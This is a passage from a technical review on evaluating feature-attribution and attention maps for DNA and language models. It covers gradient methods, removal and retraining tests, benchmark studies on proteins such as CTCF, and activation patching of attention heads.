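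Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up to the difference in output and using more steps if they don't. This check can catch a badly computed integral but not a badly chosen starting point, because the scores add up for any starting point. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, argues that every attribution method makes assumptions and that papers should report the reference (here, the starting point) and the path along with the map.

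### Logit or probability

An attribution map can be computed for the logit or for the probability derived from it. For a network with one yes-or-no output, the gradient of the probability p is the gradient of the logit times p(1 − p). At a probability of 0.99, this factor shrinks every gradient to about a hundredth of the logit's. The ranking within one plain gradient map stays the same, but scores from different sequences are no longer comparable. With integrated gradients, the factor changes along the path, so even the ranking within a map can change.

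Shrikumar and colleagues give an example in which the logit is x₁ + x₂ and the reference is 0 for both. If x₁ is 50 and x₂ is 0, the probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and x₁ gets a score of 0.5. If both are 100, the probability again rises to almost 1, and each gets 0.25. In the second case x₁ adds twice as much to the logit but gets half the score. They therefore recommend explaining the logit rather than the probability.

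Logits cause a different problem in networks with several classes. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them changes no probability. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) altered an image network by adding the same amount to every logit, based on the activity in the upper left corner. The predictions stayed the same, but Grad-CAM maps of the logits now highlighted that corner, wherever the object was. Maps of the probabilities didn't change.

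They did this deliberately, but they note it might also happen unintentionally, because training doesn't penalize such an addition. Subtracting the average of all the logits, an adjustment Shrikumar and colleagues had proposed earlier, cancels it. A network with a single output for binding doesn't have this problem, because the probability determines the logit.

### Gradients that point away from DNA

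At each position of a real sequence, the four numbers of the one-hot encoding add up to 1. The gradient also measures the effect of changes that break this rule, such as raising all four numbers at once. These changes produce inputs that match no sequence and never appear in training, so the network's response to them can be arbitrary.

Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove this part of the gradient by subtracting the average of the four values at each position. Suppose the letter is C and the gradients for A, C, G and T are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. Without the correction, C scores 0.7 and looks important. The average is 0.7, so the corrected values are 0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1, and C scores 0. The estimated effect of changing C to A is 0.2 either way, because the same amount is subtracted from both gradients.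 The correction therefore changes the height of the letters in a map, but not mutation effects estimated from differences.

Majdandzic and colleagues measured the angle between the gradient and the space of allowed inputs. In convolutional networks, which scan the sequence for short patterns, the angle exceeded 60 degrees at about 5 to 15 per cent of positions. Above 60 degrees, the meaningless part of the gradient is more than 1.7 times as long as the meaningful part. On artificial sequences with known motifs, removing the meaningless part consistently improved maps from four gradient methods, including integrated gradients.

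On real sequences, the main evidence for the correction is that the motifs looked cleaner, which shows only that the maps became more plausible. The better argument is that the part it removes doesn't correspond to any possible mutation. Majdandzic and colleagues recommend always applying the correction, but stress that it can't fix other sources of noise.

The starting point matters here too. A path from all zeros passes through points where the four numbers add up to less than 1, so the scores include the meaningless part of the gradient. If the starting values at a position add up to 1, as letter frequencies do, that part cancels out of the position's total score. The path still passes through mixtures of letters, which the network has also never seen.

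### Relevance propagation in DNABERT-2

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backward from the output score, dividing it among the units of each earlier layer according to their contributions, until it reaches the input. Shrikumar and colleagues note that its original rules give the same result as gradient times input, up to a scaling factor. Those rules don't cover attention, which multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, but a newer version, AttnLRP, handles these products.

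*Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations of the Transformer-based Genome Language Model DNABERT-2* (Kurth, Yanez Sarmiento and Renard, 2026) adapts AttnLRP to DNABERT-2, a transformer trained on DNA from many species. The model adjusts its attention scores for distance, and some of its layers multiply the outputs of two branches. The adapted method divides the relevance of each query-key product equally between query and key, and the relevance of each branch product equally between the two branches.

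DNABERT-2 reads DNA in tokens of varying length, so Kurth and colleagues also needed a rule for turning token scores into letter scores. If a five-letter token has a score of 1, each letter can receive either 1 or 0.2. Giving each letter 0.2 preserves the total but dilutes the score if only one letter matters. Most of the relevance went to the markers at the beginning and end of the sequence, much as attention sinks collect attention. Kurth and colleagues left the markers out and rescaled the remaining scores. The resulting map shows how the letters compare with one another, but not how much of the output they account for.

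They compared these maps with relevance maps of convolutional networks on two tasks: recognising human promoters and recognising fruit fly enhancers, which regulate genes. On promoters, DNABERT-2 was right 94 per cent of the time and the convolutional network 84.6 per cent. On enhancers, the accuracies were 78 and 77 per cent.

Replacing the highest-ranked letters generally lowered DNABERT-2's prediction at least as much as it lowered the convolutional network's, and replacing up to 20 per cent of the lowest-ranked letters had little effect. These results support the conclusion that AttnLRP's ranking of the letters is better than the reverse ranking. Kurth and colleagues' conclusion that the two sets of maps are similarly faithful is stronger than the results support, because the size of a drop also depends on how a network reacts to replaced letters, and the researchers tried no other explanation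 method on DNABERT-2.

The two networks' maps agreed somewhat for most promoters, but their similarity was close to 0 for enhancers, even though the networks were almost equally accurate. Kurth and colleagues suggest that the networks rely on different features, but unfaithful maps of either network would also produce this low similarity.

Every pattern that Kurth and colleagues extracted from the DNABERT-2 maps matched a motif in JASPAR, a database of binding motifs. The promoter patterns were rich in G and C, but the promoters in the data set also had a GC content of 62 per cent, against 48 per cent for the other sequences. A network that relied on composition alone could therefore produce a similar match. Kurth and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns may be spurious, so their statement that the models use plausible features "rather than confounding artifacts" goes further than this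 evidence.

### What a score can't reveal about a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two common interpretations of attribution scores are unsafe for a large group of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP. The first is that a high positive score means increasing the input would raise the output, and the second is that a score of 0 means changing the input would do nothing.

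The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear here if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, it gives each input the score it would get from its own function alone. The theorem also assumes that inputs vary continuously and that the starting point, or some of the reference data, lies outside the range of changes in question. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

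Suppose someone has to decide from the score alone whether a model's output rises or falls when an input increases. By the theorem, their chance of being right for the least favourable rising model and their chance for the least favourable falling model add up to at most 1, which is the same total they would get by tossing a coin.

Three functions show why. All of them are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so with 0 as the starting point, completeness forces the same score on each:

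| Function | Complete score at x = 2 | Gradient at x = 2 | Change in output from x = 2 to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x up to 1.5, then 3 − x | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |

With more inputs, linearity makes it possible to construct such functions for one input while the others play no part.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular data sets and three image data sets, training ten networks on each. They tested how well attributions predicted whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all, for changes of up to 10 per cent of the input's range. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients did much better on some of the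 tabular data sets, but no method did well on images. The test favours plain gradients because it uses small changes, while integrated gradients divides up the effect of a large one. But many readers use these maps to judge the effects of small changes.

A DNA position has only four possible letters, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it, but a letter's score still may not show how changing that letter would affect the output. Suppose a network reads a single letter, and its output is 1 for G and 0 for the all-zero starting point. G gets a total score of 1 whether changing it to A would leave the output at 1 or lower it to −5.

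Some methods still work despite the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, they recommend running the model on many altered inputs, which gives the right answer with any desired certainty if the output can't change too abruptly. In their ten-pixel example, this takes about 20,000 runs. A DNA sequence of 1,000 letters has only 3,000 possible single-letter mutations, so researchers can test them all and measure the exact effect of each on the model's output. This is called in silico mutagenesis. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for simple functions of correlated inputs, and shows that scoring groups of inputs can avoid it.

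### Gradients as a first filter

Mutating every letter becomes expensive with many sequences. For 10,000 sequences of 1,000 letters, it takes 30 million runs, while gradients need one forward and one backward pass per sequence. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* gives the formula for estimating every mutation from a single gradient:

estimated change = ∂F/∂x(new letter) − ∂F/∂x(present letter)

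A gradient attribution is a good first filter if the researcher then makes the highest-scoring mutations and runs the model on them. False alarms add only a few extra runs. The filter works best where the output responds almost linearly. If the gradient and integrated gradients differ greatly, the response may not be close to linear. On images of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that gradient times input did about as well as integrated gradients, which suggests that saturation is uncommon there.

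The filter selects letters that the model may use, but these letters need not be associated with binding. Haufe and colleagues list gradients, integrated gradients and relevance propagation among the methods that also give high scores to suppressor variables, such as age in their blood pressure example.

Low scores also need checking, because an input that matters can score low when the model's response to it is saturated. The researcher can mutate a random sample of low-scoring letters, one at a time. If none of 100 has an effect, about 3 per cent of the low-scoring letters could still matter. Even a sample of thousands could miss a motif that occurs twice, because mutating one copy may have no effect while the other is intact.

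## Removing parts of the input

A gradient estimates how the output would respond to a change in the input. Removing part of the input and running the model again measures that response directly. The measurement can still mislead, because something has to replace the removed part, and the model responds to the replacement too.

### The procedure in order

Take the invented network from the beginning, whose map peaks on the CTCF motif. A test of that map has five steps:

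1. State the claim. "The prediction depends on the motif more than on other parts of the sequence" can be tested. "The motif matters" is too vague, because almost any change to the input changes the output a little.
2. Choose the output to measure. For a single sequence this is usually the logit. Accuracy on a whole test set is cruder, because it changes only when a prediction crosses the threshold.
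3. Choose the replacement value before seeing any results. Here it is the motif's own letters in random order, which leaves the GC content unchanged.
4. Replace the whole highlighted part and record the change. The logit drops from 2.94 to 2.59.
5. Do the same to equally large parts that the map does not highlight.

The drop of 0.35 is hard to interpret without the fifth step. If scrambling other stretches of the same length lowers the logit by 0.02 on average, the motif matters more than they do, even though it accounts for little of the prediction. If scrambling them also lowers it by 0.35, the motif matters no more than they do, despite its peak in the map. A single comparison stretch could be unusual, so it is better to scramble a hundred and count how many have as large an effect as the motif.

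The comparison parts should have the same size and shape as the highlighted part. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blanked out 90 per cent of each image in a collection of bird photographs and trained networks on what was left. Accuracy was 0.62 when the blanked pixels were scattered at random, and 0.05 when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. Removing scattered pixels leaves traces of everything in the picture, while removing a rectangle can take out the whole bird. A 19-letter motif should therefore be compared with another run of 19 letters.

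Attention maps can pass such a test. *Identifying DNA Sequence Motifs Using Deep Learning* (2023) describes a network that recognises splice sites, the places where cells cut RNA. Changing five or ten neighbouring letters reduced the network's accuracy more where attention was high. The test measured accuracy over many sequences, so it is stronger evidence that the map shows what usually matters to the network than that it explains any one prediction.

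### Changing one letter at a time

In silico mutagenesis tests every possible single-letter mutation. Suppose an invented network gives the sequence CGATA a logit of 2.0. The table shows how each of the 15 possible mutations changes it:

| New letter | 1st letter, C | 2nd letter, G | 3rd letter, A | 4th letter, T | 5th letter, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.1 | −2.5 | – | −1.8 | – |
| C | – | −2.8 | −2.6 | −2.1 | −0.6 |
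| G | −0.1 | – | −2.3 | −2.4 | −0.3 |
| T | 0.0 | −2.5 | −2.0 | – | −0.9 |
| Average | 0.0 | −2.6 | −2.3 | −2.1 | −0.6 |

The prediction depends mostly on GAT, a little on the last A, and not at all on the C. Every mutated sequence is still ordinary DNA.

How to reduce each column to one score is a matter of convention, and averaging can hide an effect. If one new letter raises the logit by 2, another lowers it by 2 and the third leaves it unchanged, the average is 0 even though the position matters.

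A bigger weakness is that effects spread over many letters almost disappear from the map. Suppose a network adds 0.05 to the logit for every G or C in a sequence of 200 letters. Mutating one of these letters changes this contribution by at most 0.05, so a motif whose letters each add 0.5 would dominate the map. Yet replacing 60 of the Gs and Cs with As and Ts would lower the logit by 3. Single mutations can also miss inputs that duplicate each other.

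### Two scores and two curves

To test a whole map at once, researchers remove everything it ranks highly, or keep only that. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, define a score for each. Let m(x) be the probability of the predicted class for the input x, and let r be the highlighted part:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

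If the probability is 0.95 for the whole input, 0.30 without the highlighted part and 0.90 with only that part, then comprehensiveness is 0.65 and sufficiency is 0.05. A good map has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Negative sufficiency means the model is more confident with only the highlighted part than with the whole input.

Both scores depend on how much of the input counts as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues therefore average them over several cuts, from the top 1 per cent of words to the top 50 per cent. Deletion and insertion curves go further and use every cut. Rank the n letters by importance, and let pₖ be the output after removing the top k and qₖ the output when only the top k are present. The areas under the two curves are roughly

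deletion area = (p₀ + p₁ + … + pₙ) / (n + 1)

insertion area = (q₀ + q₁ + … + qₙ) / (n + 1)

With four letters, a good ranking might give deletion outputs of 0.95, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, for an area of 0.35. Removing the letters in the opposite order might give 0.95, 0.94, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.10, for an area of 0.70. A smaller deletion area is better, and so is a larger insertion area. Comprehensiveness at a cut of k is p₀ − pₖ, and sufficiency is p₀ − qₖ, so the scores and the curves are computed from the same measurements.

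DeYoung and colleagues also had people mark the words that support the right answer, which let them measure plausibility and faithfulness for the same word scores. They compared attention, gradients and LIME, a method that alters the input many times at random and fits a simple formula to the model's responses. Agreement with the marked words is the area under a precision-recall curve, and higher is better:

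| Word scores | Film reviews: agreement with people | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Reading questions: agreement with people | Reading questions: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.244 | 0.036 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.208 | 0.213 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.186 | 0.029 |

Excluding the random scores, the two measures rank the methods in opposite orders on both tasks. The method whose scores best matched the marked words was therefore the one for which removing the high-scoring words affected the model least. But on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, LIME was best on both measures. LIME has an advantage in any removal test because it computes its scores by removing words.

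### Inputs unlike anything in training

The main objection to all of these tests is that removing parts of an input produces something unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with grey holes or a DNA sequence in which half the letters are N (the symbol for an unknown letter). The output may drop because of the gaps rather than because of the information that was removed.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each test photograph with the average colour, their classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5 per cent. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed, but the original network could not use it.

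Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that replacing words causes the change in a particular trained model's output. They object that training never settled how the model should respond to the replacement, so its response depends partly on chance factors such as the random starting values of its parameters.

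In their example, a model judges whether single words are positive or negative. To explain a judgement, a researcher replaces the word with a mask token that never appeared in training. If the model gives the mask a 0.9 probability of being positive, a word with a probability of 0.95 gets an importance of 0.05. If the model gives the mask 0.5, the same word gets an importance of 0.45. Readers expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but much of this score comes from chance.

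Someone can exploit this gap on purpose. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes adding a detector that recognises inputs with parts missing, so that the model can answer them differently. On reports of medical trials, comprehensiveness for attention rose from 0.13 to 0.61, while the model's task score stayed at 58.2. Comprehensiveness for random word scores rose from 0.05 to 0.65. Comparing attention with random removal exposes the trick, because attention no longer has any advantage. The same comparison gives some protection when nobody is manipulating the test, since both removals leave the same kind of holes in the input.

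### Better replacements

One reply to the objection is to use natural-looking replacements. This is easier for DNA than for photographs or text, because any string of the four letters is a possible sequence. The software tool *inMOTIFin* (2025) can replace a motif with background sequence of a chosen GC content. It can also insert a motif into background sequences, which tests whether the motif is enough to raise the prediction.

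The replacement should differ from the original only in the property being tested. *MEDNA-DFM* (2026) describes a model that predicts where fruit fly DNA carries a certain chemical mark. Its maps highlighted the pattern GAGG and runs of As. The researchers changed GAGG to CTCC and AAAA to TATA, which kept the GC content the same. The share of marked sites that the model recognised fell from 0.930 to 0.881 with the first change alone, to 0.857 with the second alone, and further with both.

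The researchers left the sequences without the mark unchanged as a control and attributed the whole drop to the loss of real signal. But an unchanged sequence always gets the same prediction, so this control can't show whether the editing itself caused part of the drop. A better control would change the same number of other four-letter patterns in the marked sequences. The model also still recognised most of the sites, so many of its predictions probably depend on something besides these two patterns.

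Even a natural replacement can introduce a new pattern, for instance when shuffled DNA letters happen to form another motif. The usual remedy is to average the results over several replacements. This takes little compute with DNA, and the variation between results shows how much the result depends on the particular shuffle.

Averaging has worked less well in text. Hase and colleagues removed random words from sentences in five ways and measured how much accuracy the models lost. Because each method removed the same words, they took a bigger loss to mean a more disruptive replacement. Averaging over substitutes proposed by a language model regularly reduced accuracy by over ten percentage points more than the best alternative did. The least disruptive methods were replacing the words with a mask token and blocking attention to them. A likely reason is that fluent substitutes have meanings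 of their own. Almost any adjective in a one-line film review is evidence of a positive or negative verdict, whereas most random stretches of DNA contain no binding site for the protein in question.

Hase and colleagues prefer instead to train the model on incomplete inputs from the start. They gave it a second copy of each text with 50 to 95 per cent of the words removed. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 percentage points and reduced the models' sensitivity to missing words by up to 22.9 points. The training also changed the explanation scores. For yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, they searched at random for the set of words with the highest comprehensiveness. The best set scored 56 points for ordinary models and 32 for the retrained ones.

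They take this as a sign that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the earlier scores. The retrained models may instead have learned to use whichever words remained, so that each word really had less effect on their predictions. Either way, retraining produces a different model, which doesn't help someone who already has a map of the original.

### Retraining answers a different question

Hooker and colleagues answered the objection with a method called remove and retrain (ROAR). It makes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. The further accuracy falls, the better the map scores. Because the new networks are trained on images with greyed-out pixels, the altered test images resemble their training data.

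By this test, maps from plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random rankings on all three collections of photographs. Maps made by averaging the squared gradients from 15 noisy copies of each image, or by taking the variance of those gradients, did far better than random.

These results don't show that the first three methods misdescribe the original network. Suppose a DNA network relies on a motif, but GC content also separates the bound training sequences from the unbound ones. If a researcher removes the motif everywhere and retrains, the new network learns to use GC content and accuracy hardly falls, even though the original network depended on the motif. Retraining tests whether the removed information is also present elsewhere in the data. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate is not the one the maps describe.

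An artificial example they use to argue for retraining also shows this difference. It has 16 inputs, of which only four are related to the answer, and all 16 share a disturbance. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 unrelated ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they count as a failure of the simpler test. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they began removing the related inputs. But a linear model can use the unrelated inputs to cancel the disturbance, as the model in the earlier medical example used age to correct a blood pressure reading. The original model therefore probably did depend on the unrelated inputs, as the test without retraining indicated.

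Song and colleagues prove a related point with two coin tosses, where the correct answer is always the result of the first coin. Removing that coin destroys all information about the answer, so a map that marks it whatever the model does will get the best possible retraining score, even though the map contains no information about any model.

They also found that blurring maps usually improves their scores. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, but it lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is presumably because blurred maps lead to the removal of compact patches, like the rectangle in the bird photographs. The same effect may partly explain why the two successful methods did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these seemed to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels.

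The retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that these positions remain visible. If a map always marks the outline of the bird, the shape of the removed area may reveal the species. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes later variants of the test, including one that trains a single substitute network on images with half the pixels masked at random. This avoids retraining for every map, but the test still measures a substitute network instead of the original model.

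For a reader who wants to know what a particular model used, natural replacements and a matched comparison are therefore more informative than retraining.

### Five proteins, three models, five methods

Zhou and colleagues ran the most thorough removal test on DNA models so far. For the same models and methods, they also measured how well the explanations agreed with known binding sites. Besides CTCF, SP1 and TBP, they studied MAX and GATA1. MAX is an easy case like CTCF, while GATA1 tests precision because its motif is only about six letters long.

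They adapted three pretrained models to predict binding, using about 289,000 training sequences, and kept chromosome 9 for testing. The models were DNABERT-2; HyenaDNA, which uses long convolutions instead of attention; and Nucleotide Transformer v3 (NTv3), a hybrid. NTv3 was the most accurate, at 85 to 95 per cent depending on the protein. DNABERT-2 reached only 59 per cent for MAX, so its maps for that protein come from a model that had learned little.

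For each model, they compared DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, in silico mutagenesis, LIME and the categorical Jacobian. The categorical Jacobian measures how much changing each letter alters the model's predictions of the letters at other positions.

The methods disagreed about the same predictions. The average rank correlation between two methods ranged from −0.021, for integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian, to 0.373, for in silico mutagenesis and LIME. Much of this disagreement may be harmless, because most letters in a sequence hardly matter and their ranking by importance is close to random.

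Comparing the 20 highest-ranked letters avoids that problem. Zhou and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, the number of letters on both lists divided by the number on at least one. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agreed most, with a similarity of 0.494. Two lists of 20 with that similarity share about 13 letters, so these two methods agreed fairly well, although Zhou and colleagues interpret the score as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions.

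The deletion test replaced letters with N in order of importance. For CTCF in NTv3, the predicted probability fell fastest when letters were replaced in the order given by in silico mutagenesis, followed by LIME and integrated gradients. It fell slowest with DeepLIFT and the categorical Jacobian. The methods differed most within the first 20 to 50 letters, about the scale of a motif. In silico mutagenesis and LIME have an advantage in this test, as LIME did on text, because both get their scores by altering the input. Integrated gradients lacks that advantage but still had the smallest deletion area for most of the proteins, with large differences between sequences.

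For SP1 and TBP, the deletion areas were close to 1 with every method. The model may predict binding for almost any sequence full of Ns, but the insertion test is evidence against this for SP1. That test starts from a sequence of Ns, so such a model would have had a large insertion area, whereas the areas for SP1 were clearly smaller than for the other proteins.

That leaves at least two explanations. The maps may rank the letters badly, or the prediction may depend on the composition of the whole sequence. In the second case, no small group of letters is decisive, and even a perfect map would produce a slow decline. Changing the GC content of the whole sequence would help distinguish between these explanations. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing every deletion curve with one for random masking, but their results don't include that comparison.

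To measure agreement with biology, they found the stretch of motif length with the highest total score and calculated how much of the known binding site it covered. In NTv3, the results depended heavily on the protein:

| Protein | Accuracy of NTv3 | Typical overlap with the known site |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.950 | Median above 0.5 with every method |
| MAX | 0.885 | Median 0.2 to 0.4 |
| GATA1 | 0.941 | Median 0.2 to 0.4, but near 0 for the categorical Jacobian |
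| SP1 | 0.872 | Near 0 with every method |
| TBP | 0.853 | Near 0 with every method |

The overlap measures plausibility and the deletion area measures faithfulness. The two measures agreed across proteins, with CTCF doing well on both and SP1 and TBP doing badly on both, but they did not agree across methods. All five methods covered most of the CTCF site in a typical sequence, but deleting positions in the order given by some methods lowered the prediction much faster than using the order given by others. A biologist who compared the five maps with the known site would have found them all acceptable and could not have told which were more faithful.

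These are summaries over many sequences. Finding out how often a plausible map is unfaithful would require counting the individual maps that match the site but fail the deletion test.

Plausibility and faithfulness can also improve together. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained image networks to keep their Grad-CAM maps on the object. Compared with another method of guiding the maps, this greatly increased the overlap with the object and made the deletion area 39 per cent smaller. Part of that gain may come from the shape of the removed region, since blacking out one compact object is more damaging than blacking out pixels around the edges.

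### A regulatory element in the wrong place

A researcher can also move part of a sequence instead of removing it. This changes only the arrangement of the letters, so it tests whether a model uses an element the way a cell does or just responds to its composition.

*The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) did this with promoters from the bacterium *E. coli*. These contain two short patterns, TTGACA and TATAAT, about 17 letters apart. If a mutation weakens the second pattern, a stretch rich in A and T called the UP element can compensate, but only if it lies in front of the first pattern. Cheng and Zhang gave five genomic models synthetic 100-letter sequences and recorded the log-likelihood, which is higher when the model assigns higher probabilities to the letters.

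HyenaDNA scored sequences with a weakened pattern and compensating elements above sequences with only the weakened pattern 63 per cent of the time, and Evo2-1B, with a billion parameters, did so 60 per cent of the time. When the comparison sequences contained the same elements but with the UP element in the wrong place, all five models preferred the correct arrangement only 40 to 52 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, so the earlier scores may not reflect knowledge of compensation. The test is solvable, since a formula with about 100 parameters and the rules of promoters built in was right 98 per cent of the time.

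In further tests on three of the models, they moved the UP element behind both patterns and, separately, varied the share of A and T in the rest of the sequence from 30 to 80 per cent:

| Model | UP element in the right place | UP element in the wrong place | Difference | Correlation of score with A and T content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | −139.83 | −140.29 | −0.46 | 0.78 |
| Evo2-1B | −137.12 | −136.57 | +0.55 | 0.96 |
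| Caduceus | −146.73 | −145.98 | +0.75 | 0.87 |

Evo2-1B and Caduceus scored the element higher in the wrong place, but the differences are too small to support Cheng and Zhang's description of this as "inverting biological reality". Each HyenaDNA average comes from 30 sequences whose scores have a standard deviation of about 4, so if the sequences are independent, a difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1. If the other models' scores vary as much, it is safer to conclude that none of the three models scored the element clearly higher in either place. The scores depend much more on A and T content. HyenaDNA's average score changed by about 21 units over the range tested.

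Evo2-1B's result is more informative than HyenaDNA's because Evo2-1B was trained on diverse genomes. HyenaDNA was trained on the human genome, so there is little reason to expect it to have learned the rules of bacterial promoters. Also, a log-likelihood is not a prediction of promoter strength, so a model could contain information about promoters that this score doesn't reveal.

HyenaDNA's scores also show how a removal test can support the wrong interpretation. The model responded to the letters of the UP element mostly because they are As and Ts, so moving the element to the wrong place lowered the score by only 0.46. Leaving the element out lowered the score by 3.70. A map that highlighted the element would therefore have passed the test, and a biologist might have concluded that the model recognises it.

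## Removing attention heads and other components

The tests in the previous section changed the input. They can show which letters a prediction depends on, but not which part of the network used them, and many claims about attention maps concern a particular part. If a head puts high weights on pairs of genes that regulate each other, a biologist may conclude that the model uses this head to work out regulation. To test this, a researcher changes the head while the model runs, lets the later layers continue as usual, and measures

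effect = output with the replacement − output without it

In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson compute this effect for each head of a language model. They measure the effect on the probability of the expected answer and average it over many prompts.

### Ways to change a head

The result depends heavily on the replacement. Take an invented head that attends to three positions with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and values of 5, 4 and 3. Its output is 4.7, and the later layers simply add this to the logit:

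| Intervention | New output of the head | Effect on the logit | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the output to zero | 0 | −4.7 | Everything the head adds, including what it adds for every input |
| Set the output to its average over many inputs, here 4.5 | 4.5 | −0.2 | What the head adds for this input in particular |
| Make the three weights equal | 4.0 | −0.7 | Whether it matters where the head attends |
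| Block the connection to the first position | 3.5 | −1.2 | Whether it matters that the head reads from that position |
| Insert the output from another input, here 2.3 | 2.3 | −2.4 | Whether it matters how the two inputs differ, as far as this head passes it on |

Zeroing has the largest effect because this head adds about 4.5 whatever the input is, and the later layers were trained with that amount present. The model does depend on this constant amount, but the effect of −4.7 gives almost no information about this input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider using the average slightly more principled, since zero activity has no special meaning. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such tests, recommends zeroing only where no suitable second input exists.

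Making a head's attention weights equal leaves its value vectors in place. If zeroing the head damages the output but equalizing its weights does not, the output depends on something the head copies but not on the pattern in its attention map. Equalizing the weights is therefore a more relevant test of an attention map than zeroing the head.

Researchers block a connection by removing one attention score, as in the self-repair examples, and the softmax redistributes its weight to the other positions. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), a study of how hints in a prompt sway language models, uses a milder version. It adds log λ to the scores of the chosen tokens, which multiplies their weights by λ before the softmax rescales them. In the example, λ = 0.1 lowers the first weight from 0.8 to 0.29 rather than 0.08 because of the rescaling.

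Changing an attention head normally affects every component after it, so the effect may reach the output directly or through another head. Path patching separates these two routes by letting the change reach only one chosen later component.

### Choosing the other input

Activation patching is the slow but direct test that gradients approximate. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activity, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces one part's activity with the saved version. If "Paris" becomes more likely and "Rome" less likely, that part passes on information about which landmark the prompt names.

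The second input determines what the test can find. Using activity from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would reveal the parts that deal with language. Neither test would find a part that only detects that the answer is a place, because that is true of all three prompts. In a DNA model, a second sequence that scrambles the motif but keeps the GC content reveals the parts that respond to the motif, while one that keeps the motif but changes the GC content reveals the parts that respond to composition.

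The result also depends on which run receives the inserted activity. Inserting activity from the scrambled sequence into a run on the intact one tests whether a part is necessary for the prediction. Inserting activity from the intact sequence into a run on the scrambled one tests whether the part is sufficient to restore it. Suppose a network predicts binding only if two heads each detect a motif, and the scrambled sequence has neither motif. Breaking either head's output destroys the prediction, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If one detected motif is enough, restoring either head brings the prediction back, while breaking only one changes nothing.

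Zhang and Nanda found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) that the choice of output measure and the method of corrupting the input can both change which parts of the model look important. As with input removal, it is safest to choose both before looking at the results.

### Controls

Head removals need the same kind of comparison as input removals. *Many Biases, One Circuit* examined 76 cases in which an answer suggested in the prompt had changed the model's answer. Replacing the outputs of three heads that read the suggestion with their outputs from the same prompt without the suggestion undid 17 of these changes. Doing the same with three random heads from the same range of layers still undid 10.

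Random sets should match the chosen set in size and come from the same layers, since a head's position affects how much influence it can have. *Many Biases, One Circuit* uses between one and 30 random sets depending on the test, but a single set may, by chance, contain one very important head or none.

Patching needs further controls, because inserted activity can disturb a model without carrying any relevant information. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) describes repeating the procedure with random numbers in place of the saved activity. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) adds a more specific control, with saved activity from a prompt that has the same rule but different tokens. Any remaining effect must come from something other than the particular tokens.

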